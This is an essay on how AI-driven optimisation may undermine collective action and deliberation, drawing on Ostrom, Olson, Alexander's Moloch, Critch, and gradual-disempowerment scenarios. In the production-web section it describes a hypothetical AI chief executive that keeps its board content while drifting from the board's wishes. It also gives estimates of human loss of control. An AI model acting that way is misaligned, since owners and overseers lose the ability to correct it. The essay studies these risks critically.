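# How AI-driven optimisation affects collective action and institutions' capacity to coordinate

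## Collective action problems, institutions and automated optimisation

A collective action problem is a situation in which each member of a group gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The coastal fishery at Alanya, in southern Turkey, had one in the early 1970s. About 100 fishers worked the same waters from small boats, and some spots were much better than others. Ostrom (1990) recounts in *Governing the Commons* that crews competed for the good spots, their costs rose, and their quarrels sometimes turned violent. No crew could stop the competition alone, because a crew that held back left the best spots to others.

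Societies deal with such problems largely through institutions, which are lasting sets of rules, roles and expectations for settling common affairs. Examples include courts, regulators and a fishery's rules about who may set nets where. Firms, governments and citizens now hand many of their decisions to software that pursues a set objective. People disagree about whether this makes it easier or harder to act together, and the debate draws on a few older ideas from economics and political science.

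### The public-goods game

Economists study collective action problems with a simple game. Four people hold 10 coins each and decide privately how many to put into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 40 becomes 64 and each person ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 30 becomes 48 and everyone receives 12. The contributors end with 12, while the free-rider, who benefits without contributing, ends with 22. Whatever the other three do, a player ends up with 6 more coins by keeping all 10 than by contributing them.

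Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the general form of a player's income as *y* − *g* + *aG*, where *y* is the starting sum, *g* is the player's contribution, *G* is the group's total contribution and *a* is the amount each member gets back per coin in the pool. Contributing a coin costs the player 1 − *a*, so a selfish player gives nothing if *a* is below 1. The group gains from each coin if *a* times the number of members is above 1. The dilemma exists when both conditions hold, as they do here, where *a* is 0.4 and the four members together get back 1.6 coins for each coin contributed.

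Real players are less selfish than this arithmetic assumes, at least at first. In a later chapter in Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, Ostrom notes that people who play such a game once tend to contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. Contributions fall when the game is repeated. When Fehr and Gächter had groups of four play ten rounds, between 53 and 75 per cent of players gave nothing in the last one. Fehr and Gächter then let players pay to punish one another. Each penalty point took a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher paid 1 token for one point and 30 for ten. Average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of what players had. In groups that kept the same members throughout, 82.5 per cent of players gave everything in the final round. In *Public goods game*, a guide for teachers, Giamattei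 and Llavador (2020) tell instructors to expect a similar pattern in the classroom, with contributions falling over time and rising when students can punish free-riders.

In a pure coordination game, no one is tempted to break the agreement. Drivers may not care which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, and once they have settled on a side, a driver who switches puts herself in danger. Such a convention has to be announced but needs little enforcement. Many real problems combine the need to coordinate with a temptation to cheat. The Alanya fishers needed a list of sites far enough apart that their nets did not interfere, which suited everybody, but they also needed a way to keep a crew off the best site on another crew's day. Coordination in the broad sense means arranging separate choices so that they fit together, which includes keeping to an agreement that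 each party is tempted to break.

### Which groups organise

*The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even when they are all rational and agree on the goal, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, it becomes less likely that one member or a handful will gain enough to find it worth providing for everybody, and the group becomes harder to organise. Together, these effects make larger groups less likely to act on their common interest. Olson found a forerunner in the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part, whereas a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

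In a small group, one member may have a large enough stake to contribute whatever the others do. Suppose one player in the four-person game received three-quarters of the pool. Each coin she put in would return 1.2 coins to her, so she would gain by contributing even if nobody else did, and the others would share the remaining quarter without contributing. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and noted that its smaller members tend to exploit the larger ones. In what he called a "latent" group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. Such a group acts only under coercion or with a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors receive. His example was the American Medical Association, which offered doctors technical journals and help against malpractice suits. He argued that its lobbying power was a by-product of these services.

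In politics, small groups with concentrated interests therefore tend to beat large groups with scattered ones. An industry of a few firms can organise to win a tariff at the expense of millions of consumers, none of whom loses enough to make a campaign worthwhile. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He recognised that business can also lose, because businesses taken together are themselves a large latent group, and they had failed to stop the growth of progressive taxation and social welfare law.

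Ostrom stresses, however, that Olson left open what intermediate-sized groups would do, and that he defined them by how noticeable each member's actions are. An easy way to see who contributes could therefore improve a group's prospects for collective action without changing its size.

### The commons, and people who governed theirs

The ecologist Garrett Hardin reached an equally bleak conclusion about shared resources in a 1968 *Science* article. He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing. Every herder therefore keeps adding animals, and "ruin is the destination toward which all men rush". Hardin thought that the users could not solve the problem themselves and that someone had to impose a solution from outside. Ten years later he said the alternatives were private enterprise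 or socialism.

Ostrom accepted the logic but disputed that it describes every real pasture. She illustrated the case for outside control with two herders. If both show restraint, each earns 10; if both overgraze, they earn nothing; if only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing cuts the 11 to 9, which makes restraint the better choice. But this assumes that the authority catches every overgrazer and fines nobody else. If it makes mistakes, restraint pays in Ostrom's example only if an overgrazer is at least 50 percentage points more likely to be fined than a herder who kept to the limit. Governments have often lacked the information and staff to achieve this. Several states, among them Nepal and Niger, nationalised forests that villages had long regulated. They employed too few foresters and paid them so little that bribes became common, and forests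 that had limited access became open to all.

At Alanya the fishers worked out a remedy themselves, over more than a decade of trial and error. Each September they listed the eligible fishers and the named sites, and drew lots for starting places. Every crew moved one site east each day until January, then west when the fish reversed their migration, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. Policing took little effort, because the crew whose turn it was would arrive early and object to any boat already there. The state had some role, since national law gave fishing cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and the fishers deposited their agreement with the mayor and the gendarmes. The SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from researchers at Arizona State University, records 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983, with the surplus crews waiting to rotate in. The case is good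 evidence that users can build such a system, but weaker evidence about how long one lasts, because the file's contributors could find no later news of the fishery.

Ostrom had better evidence on duration from irrigation systems in Spain and mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan, some of them centuries old. Comparing these, she drew out eight "design principles":

1. Clear boundaries mark off the resource and the people who may use it.
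2. The rules on use suit local conditions and correspond to what users must supply in labour, materials or money.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties for breaking a rule depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and usually start low.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
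7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. In larger systems, users organise all this in layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

Ostrom called her list of design principles speculative and declined to say that every item was necessary. She also drew it from communities that had survived, which leaves open whether failed ones had the same features. According to *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, failed cases usually lack them. This correlation supports the view that the principles help communities survive, but does not prove it.

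It is hard to explain how users of a shared resource start making rules, because rules benefit every user, including those who did nothing to draw them up. Writing rules is therefore a second collective action problem, on top of the one they are meant to solve, and enforcing them is a third. According to Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong, some users of shared resources overcome these problems and others do not. Communication helps. In laboratory versions of the commons, people overharvested, as the theory predicts, when they decided anonymously and could not talk, but not when they could meet face to face.

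### Why repetition helps

People who will meet again can make their future cooperation depend on whether others cooperate now. Suppose the four players repeat their game with no fixed end, and each contributes everything until somebody fails to, after which nobody contributes again. A player who cheats gains 6 once, by getting 22 instead of 16, but loses 6 in every later round, by getting 10 instead of 16.

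Whether this deters her depends on the weight she gives to the next round compared with the present one. Call it *w*, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects both her patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Her future losses are worth 6*w* + 6*w*² + 6*w*³ and so on, which adds up to 6*w*/(1 − *w*). Cheating does not pay if that sum is at least 6, and so if *w* is at least one half. In general, cooperation can hold when

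*w* ≥ gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss from later punishment),

with both amounts measured per round. A bigger temptation raises the threshold and a harsher punishment lowers it. Slow detection raises it too. If the others took one extra round to notice the cheat, she would pocket the 6 twice, and the weight required would climb from 0.5 to about 0.71.

The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Four players who all expect one another to give nothing will keep giving nothing, and in theory repeated games can settle anywhere from no cooperation to full cooperation. If selfish players know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to contribute in it, which removes the reason to contribute in the round before, and so on back to the start. Ostrom objected on practical grounds that such models usually assume that everyone learns without effort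 what everyone else did and that one lapse ends cooperation for good. Members of the lasting communities she studied put real effort into watching each other, and they often let a first offender off with a small fine. The same arithmetic also applies to cooperation that harms outsiders, as when sellers keep their prices high together.

### Deliberation and automated optimisation

The Alanya fishers settled their list of sites at a yearly meeting in a coffeehouse. Such a meeting leaves room for deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before making a collective decision. A vote can add up people's existing preferences, but deliberation may change what they want or propose. For example, a fisher who came to claim the best site for himself might end up proposing a rotation.

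*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, divides the work of governing into input, processing and feedback. Citizens send in demands and information, officials turn these into decisions, and the public learns the results in a form it can understand and contest. They describe what is at stake as a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions. A failure at any of the three stages can damage that capacity, even if the other two work well.

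Automated optimisation is the use of software to choose whatever scores best on a stated objective, expressed as a formula called the objective function, with little or no human judgement in each case. An online shop might let a program reset every price several times a day to whatever figure is predicted to bring the most profit. A welfare agency might use a program to score each claim by the overpayment likely to be recovered, and suspend the highest-scoring claims automatically. People still choose the objective in both cases, but nobody considers the individual customer or claimant, and anything the formula omits has no effect on the result. The Alanya fishers had agreed on equal turns, but a program with the sole objective of maximising their total catch might well send the most skilful crews to the best sites every day.

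Writers hold four views on how AI-driven optimisation will affect collective action. Some expect competition to force people out of decisions. They describe a multipolar trap, in which each party must sacrifice something it values or lose to those who do, so firms and governments automate because their rivals have. Others expect optimisation to displace deliberation, as institutions pursue fixed measures of what people want and give them fewer occasions to argue about it and change their minds. A third, more hopeful group expects AI agents, which buy, price or negotiate on someone's behalf, to make agreements cheaper. They appeal to the Coase theorem, the proposition that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights at the start. A fourth group thinks that institutions will adapt to automation, and that politics will decide who gains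 and who loses.

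## The view that competition forces people out of decisions

Some writers expect people to lose control of firms and governments without anyone having planned it. They think a company that leaves its decisions to people will lose business to one that lets software decide, and its managers will have to copy the rival or close. The argument is older than today's AI systems. Its best-known version is the blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), in which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks why people keep up systems they all hate. Moloch was an ancient god whose worshippers supposedly sacrificed children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for any system that nobody runs and nobody can stop alone.

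### How a trap forms

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the thousand farms wipe out their profits. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's waste. If every owner runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Others copy him, and by the time 400 filters are off, the owners who aren't filtering earn $600, less than they earned when everybody filtered. All the owners but one then sign a pact to switch their filters back on. The one who stays out earns $999 again, and the others gradually switch their filters off too.

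Switching off saves an owner $300 and costs him $1 in dirtier water, so he gains $299 whatever the others do, but the farms as a group lose $700. This is the public-goods game with a thousand players, each of whom gets back a third of a cent for every dollar he contributes.

Another example involves no agreement to break. Some rats land on an island full of food and have time to make art. They breed until food runs short. Then a rat that gives up art to forage longer leaves more offspring than one that does not, and after enough generations there are no artists left, without any rat having to choose this outcome or even notice it.

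Alexander calls both cases multipolar traps. Competitors prosper if they sacrifice another value for more of what the competition rewards, and the rest copy them or drop out. In the end, the competitors' relative positions are roughly unchanged, but all of them have lost the value. Competition could eliminate human judgement in the same way. A bank whose loan officers hear applicants out may lose customers to a bank whose software answers in seconds. Once both banks use the software, neither has an advantage, and applicants no longer get a hearing at either bank.

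### Four restraints, and why technology may weaken them

Most of life is not like the island at its worst, and Alexander gives four reasons. One is spare resources. Rats that have just landed have resources to spare for art, as do people in a rich economy. He worries that software minds able to copy themselves might multiply until they had used up any surplus. Another reason is physical limits. A slaveholder who works people to death loses their labour, so their bodily needs limit what he can demand. Stimulants, cheap nutrition and tracking devices would let him demand more, and a machine that does the same work has no such needs.

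A third protection is that competitors often have to give people what they want. Companies have to please customers and offer terms that workers will accept, and politicians have to please voters. Alexander thinks this protection fails wherever competitors can win without pleasing people. In his example of a coffee plantation, if the growers find a pesticide that raises yields but harms drinkers who do not know about it, they can sell more coffee while serving their customers worse. If someone invents a robot picker, the growers no longer have to please human pickers. The market does not protect values that neither the buyers nor the workers hold, such as the survival of a rare bird on the plantation's land. In politics, better techniques of persuasion could let a party win votes without governing well.

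The last restraint is coordination, through governments, professional codes, guilds, customs and friendships that change people's incentives. New technology might improve coordination, but people also use it to build payment and trading systems that no authority can trace or stop. The bodies that coordinate others also have competitors of their own. For example, a government that protects its citizens from harmful competition at home may still be in an arms race abroad.

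Alexander concluded that only a single power with no rivals could end such competition for good, and he hoped that power would be a superintelligent machine that shares human values. Most people can accept his diagnosis without accepting this remedy. A ruler without rivals has no one to correct its mistakes, and the remedy would also take people out of most decisions that matter.

### How better individual choices can slow everyone down

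The fish farmers knowingly pollute a shared lake, but people can also end up worse off when each just takes the fastest route to work, as the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, because if one route were busier some would switch. With 2,000 cars on each narrow road, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

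Now the authorities open a shortcut that takes no time and joins the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers use it, which is still less than 45. So every driver takes the first narrow road, the shortcut and the second narrow road, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes. They would each save 15 minutes if they all agreed to ignore the shortcut.

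The shortcut is useful if few people take it. If the other drivers keep splitting evenly between the old routes, the average trip is shortest, at about 64.7 minutes, when 500 drivers use the shortcut. The average returns to 65 minutes when 1,000 use it, and rises to 67.5 with 2,000 and 80 with all 4,000. A navigation app that tells every driver about the shortcut therefore gives each of them correct advice but lengthens everyone's trip. Achieving the shortest average also requires a way to choose the 500, since their trip takes 45 minutes and everyone else's takes 67.5. The Alanya fishers solved a similar problem by taking turns.

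The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if delays rise in a straight line with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route spend at most 4/3 as long in total as they would under the best possible plan. In the example, the ratio is 80 to 64.7, or about 1.24. No fixed limit holds for every kind of road, and the ratio can be much higher if a road jams suddenly once traffic passes a threshold. The 4/3 limit also does not apply to the fish farmers, who can lose all their profits. The harm from uncoordinated optimisation therefore depends on how steeply one person's choice worsens the outcome for others, which varies from case to case.

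### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, applied this reasoning to an economy of automated companies. In his story, technology firms sell managers software that recommends profitable decisions, and the managers discover that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that let it do so act faster and make more deals, so their competitors adopt it or fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade increasingly with one another. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers with software and robots.

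Goods become very cheap, which makes the change hard to oppose. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and courts that judge monopolies by whether consumers suffer see no reason to intervene. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time the public agrees that something has gone wrong, it depends too heavily on the companies to shut them down. Their production then uses up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

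Critch then varies the story. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, until countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it tends to continue when someone interferes and that it hardly matters who carries out which step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off will catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away. Similarly, stopping one company from automating would achieve little, since another would take its business. Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself and give companies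 more cooperative ways to deal with one another.

The variants make it plausible that the order of events matters little, but they are not independent evidence, because Critch wrote the same competitive pressure into each. One admirer of the post objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what the efficient ones do.

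The more contested claim is that the process could continue even if every company's AI were "aligned", which in this debate means doing roughly what its owners want. Critch explained how in the discussion below the post. Suppose a board hands the running of its company to an AI chief executive that follows the board's wishes closely. At first the AI meets with the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even after it warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. As with the filters on the lake, every board would prefer that all companies kept their meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

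Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied that this AI is not aligned at all. In his view, an AI that keeps the board content from week to week while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. An AI that really worked for the owners would tell them where the competition was leading. If food and oxygen ran short, it would try as hard to secure them for its owners as other systems tried to secure factories. Christiano could not see how shareholders would end up with nothing from companies they own, as they do in the story, if the companies' systems were on their side.

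Christiano also doubted that a company would lose much of its position by looking after people. He considered a case where investors on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income in growth, while one who spends more on human needs reinvests 95 per cent. He estimated that the more generous investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share would fall by only about a third.

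Critch answered that the advantage of ignoring human values could be larger early on, and that AI systems might bargain more easily over simple goals, such as producing more, than over complicated ones, such as protecting a way of life. Systems devoted to production would then cooperate with each other better than the societies that built them do. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, he argued, so he saw no reason for competition to favour companies that cooperate in this way. Critch replied that two companies could still agree to charge each other less where both gained. This explains some deals between companies, but not why they would join forces against their owners' interests.

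Another participant pointed out that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down, and that these governments have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Critch was less confident. He estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more this century that rival cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out, and about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. But he accepted a reader's summary that the first scenario requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and is not very plausible if either failure is much less severe. This is a weaker claim than the post suggests, because either better alignment or better coordination could be enough to avoid extinction, although companies in a hurry may not wait for better alignment.

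### Losing the power to bargain

If Christiano's reply is right, owners are protected, but people who live mainly on wages need some other reason for companies and governments to serve them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the reason has largely been that companies and governments cannot do without them as workers, customers and taxpayers. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed. This source of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

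Suppose a factory's workers produce goods worth $100,000 a day, and the owner pays them $60,000 and keeps the rest. A strike costs him $40,000 a day, so he has good reason to negotiate. If machines could do the same work for $70,000 a day, he could switch to them during the strike and lose only $10,000 a day. If they could do it for $60,000 or less, the strike would cost him nothing. The workers would lose their leverage once he was able to replace them, even if he never bought a machine.

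Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the state. A government funded by taxes on people's work benefits when those people are healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to give citizens a say. Governments also rely on people to staff offices and police streets, and those people can refuse orders, whereas software that follows instructions would not. Citizens would keep the legal right to vote, but a government would risk less by ignoring or restricting it.

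On this view, competition can push people out of decisions even if no employer or official wants that. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that give it up. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy a capable AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay social security contributions for human workers and follow minimum wage and safety rules, while software carries few equivalent costs. Expectations may speed up the change. If students and employers think machines will soon take over a skill, they stop investing in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives companies another reason to automate.

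People might still live comfortably for a while. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Rising incomes and strong growth would fit the early stages of either, so observers could not use them to tell the two apart.

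People who saw this coming might vote to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies which profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and so become wealthier still. Economists who study AI have long worried that it will concentrate wealth. Olson's account of small groups gives another reason to take the companies' influence seriously, because a few firms with a great deal at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who have each lost some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might lose power altogether if owners let AI make decisions that are too fast and numerous for anyone to check.

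The argument rests on two figures for the United States, where consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy and about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for labour. Labour's share has barely changed in over a century, despite the arrival of tractors, assembly lines and computers, so people who expect workers to adapt again can cite it too. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may come to do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. That is a forecast about how capable and how cheap AI will become, and the past stability of labour's share can't confirm or refute it.

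The link between being needed and being well treated is also looser than the argument suggests. Slave economies depended on the people they brutalised. As Alexander's example implies, needing people's labour gives a slaveholder a reason to keep them alive, and not much more. Being needed helped workers most where they could legally refuse to work, form unions and vote. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test of the argument about taxes. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, which fits the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast some of the bargaining power that helped to create them, though Norway still needs its citizens' work in a way that a fully automated economy would not.

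### Whether competition is really so strong

All three versions of the view assume that competition punishes anyone who keeps a value that makes them less competitive. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander that this describes perfect competition, in which no one has any slack, and that actual competition is rarely like that. He points out that kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break and that coffee is not regularly poisoned. He thinks people who despair assume that anyone who can sacrifice something to become more competitive must do so. His next post, *Perfect Competition*, argues that because perfect competition would destroy everything of value except what it rewards, and plenty of value remains, competition must be imperfect.

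The deduction is sound, but it concerns the present, and Alexander had already said that restraints hold competition back today. He forecasts that they will weaken. A rebuttal would have to show that AI leaves the imperfections in place, and some of them look vulnerable to it. A customer who stays with a slow supplier out of habit may switch once software compares every supplier for her, and a company's hard-won skills protect it less if a rival can buy the same skills by the hour. Other imperfections, such as ownership of land or a licence to operate, depend little on software.

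Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply published on a blog about economics and science, disagrees, arguing that people are not wholly selfish and do not need to be saints to escape most traps. Alexander imagines a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who objects. Nintil replies that somebody would complain to his family over dinner, his relatives would not kill him, and word that everyone hated the rule would spread between households until it collapsed. Formal models leave out family ties, although nearly everyone has them.

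Businesses escape traps too. PayPal and a competitor, X.com, exhausted themselves competing in 1999, then merged on equal terms in early 2000. Merging would also work on Alexander's lake. Each filter is worth $1 a month to every farm, so a company that owned 301 farms would gain by running filters on all of them even if nobody else did. But competitors who stop fighting may also start to overcharge. Nintil regards some cartels as useful, for example in a dying industry that needs to shrink in an orderly way, though customers may disagree.

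Nintil cites research on whether countries competing for investment weaken their rules in response to each other. The research found no such race in pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in labour regulation. This counts against the version of Critch's story in which strict countries always give way. Nintil accepts that some traps are real, including arms races and the pursuit of degrees for show, and that the spread of weapons such as engineered diseases could require new global institutions.

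Much of Nintil's reply depends on people making the decisions. It argues that markets are made up of people, who care about more than profit, so a manager may decline to do something profitable because she thinks it wrong. This describes companies with human managers well, but it is a weaker answer to the prediction that companies will replace those managers with software. Software that maximises profit will not turn down a profitable action on moral grounds unless somebody builds that into its objective. Nintil also suggests that if robots take most jobs, their immensely rich owners could give away a tiny fraction of their wealth and everyone would live well. Even if they did, everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity, and this dependence worries Kulveit and colleagues.

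### Traps that agreement can fix, and those it cannot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. In the first, competition leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative, as in arms races and the lake example. Nobody wants this outcome and all the parties would welcome an agreement to avoid it, so the task is to make one that holds, which can be very hard.

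In the other kind of case, competition favours some values over others, and the winners do not want to stop. Carlsmith starts from Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with good values can copy whatever ruthless competitors do to gain resources, and differ from them only in how they use those resources. If so, good values are not a disadvantage. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust" that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy would get it to the next one 1 per cent faster, the locust would burn it. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would not, and would fall behind. A treaty would not help, because the locust does not want anything that a slower pace would give it. The rats' island is closer to this case than to the lake, since the rats that forage all day gain from the competition and the artists disappear.

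Carlsmith's distinction helps to clarify the earlier dispute. Critch's boards all wish that they could keep their meetings, so a rule that bound them all equally would leave each better off. AI developers who would all prefer to test their systems for longer are in a similar position. But if some owners do not mind whether people stay in charge, they have no reason to agree to such a rule, and the others would have to compel them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but he worries that the power to impose them could become oppressive or prevent a society from changing.

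He expects that once technology has advanced far enough, people will be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, and he thinks keeping human work central to the economy would require massive restrictions on competition. People could still keep control if AI systems did all the work but people decided what it was for, as a parent does when she hires a guard to protect her children. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the parent can pay the guard only because she has an income, and that most people's income comes from their own work. The arrangement could still last if people held secure property or had reliable political rights before their labour lost its value.

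The locusts are a thought experiment about the very distant future, and even then the damage they do may be limited. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage over attackers in space, in which case locusts could seize only part of what others held. On Earth, creditors, courts and tax inspectors would soon restrain a company that burned resources purely to grow, so for now that restraint depends on how well those institutions work.

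### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual decline overlook how seldom people stay quiet when they see their livelihoods and influence slipping away. He focuses on the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. He finds that every feedback in both scenarios makes matters worse. Job losses weaken voters, weaker voters get worse policies, and worse policies lead to more job losses. Neither scenario includes feedback in which the harm provokes a reaction that slows it down.

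Jedlička lists processes that could produce such a reaction. People form movements for and against a technology. They may resist it more when they feel someone is pushing it on them, or grow attached to it and defend it. Countries adopt it at different speeds. Early choices can also become hard to reverse, whether they favour automation or restrict it. He particularly emphasises interpretation, because people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widespread belief that AI will make people powerless could likewise set off strikes, new laws or a change of government well before the belief came true.

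The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and organise. They answer that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another faster than people could respond. This explains why resistance might fail, but they do not describe who would resist, with what means and at what point. Without that account, it is hard to say whether the decline they describe is likely or merely possible. The same gap appears in Critch's story, in which governments want to shut the companies down but find no way to do it short of civil war.

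Opposition may not improve outcomes, and Jedlička does not claim that it would. He expects trajectories to branch, reverse or break off suddenly, and he criticises the gradual scenarios for discounting major social conflict. A government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner, which would hasten the loss of bargaining power that the protesters were trying to prevent. His historical comparisons, such as the growth of the arms industry, illustrate that people shape technologies as well as adapt to them, but they do not show how often resistance succeeds.

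Whether resistance works depends largely on when it starts. A strike hurts a company while it still needs its workers, and a tax revolt frightens a government while it still needs people's taxes, so a public that waits for unmistakable harm may have little left to withhold. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the technology arrives. If an upheaval came that early, companies and governments would still have to bargain with the public.

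## The view that optimisation displaces deliberation

Institutions can push people out of decisions even when they face no competition. A town council, for example, might hand a dispute to software because software is quicker than a public meeting and seems fairer. Some writers think that councils, courts and agencies that do this often enough will lose the ability to notice that a policy has failed and to agree on another. If the software's goal was a mistake, or suits only some of the people it affects, correcting it requires someone to object and someone in charge who listens and is free to change course.

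### Three residents and an empty plot

Suppose a council asks three residents what it should do with an empty plot of land, and they rank the options like this:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Housing | Road |
| Ben | Housing | Road | Park |
| Chloe | Road | Park | Housing |

Ana and Chloe prefer the park to housing. Ana and Ben prefer housing to the road. Ben and Chloe prefer the road to the park. Whatever the council picks would therefore lose to one of the other options by two votes to one. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

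If the residents voted in two rounds, whoever set the order of the votes would decide the winner. The option left out of the first round would always win, because the park beats housing but loses to the road, housing beats the road but loses to the park, and the road beats the park but loses to housing. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second would produce a tie, with three points for each option.

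In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings are, and showed that none can meet three conditions most people would want. The first is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's choice between the park and housing depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of the road. The third is that no single person gets her way whatever the others want.

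Not every group gets stuck. Majority cycles do not arise, for instance, when people are choosing how much to spend and each likes an amount less the further it is from her favourite. Software could also get round the theorem by measuring how much each resident would gain, instead of using only their rankings. But then somebody has to choose the measure, and programs that work perfectly could pick different projects if they use different measures. A program that counted what residents would pay might pick housing, if Ben is the richest of the three. One that counted daily users might pick the road, and one that counted health benefits might pick the park.

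Arrow's theorem applies to committees as well as computers, so a meeting has no better rule for combining rankings. But people in a meeting can change the problem. Chloe may explain that she wants the road only because the bus cannot reach her mother's clinic. If the council can reroute the bus, she may move the park to first place, and the park then beats both alternatives. Talking can also fail, or reveal a disagreement nobody had noticed. The case for deliberation is that it sometimes produces an option or a reason that was not on the list, which a program that only ranks the listed options cannot do.

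### Why "apolitical" optimisation is circular

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that political agreement has to come before optimisation, although people sometimes hope that AI will find answers to social problems that stand above politics. A factory can use software to predict machine breakdowns without much debate, because everyone wants fewer breakdowns and few people mind how the software detects odd vibrations. When schools want software to improve children's learning, people agree on the aim, but parents and teachers may object to tracking pupils' behaviour and friendships to achieve it. A government that wants software to make "better" political decisions does not yet have an aim, because people disagree about what would be better. The software cannot start without an objective function, and choosing one requires the agreement that the software was supposed to supply.

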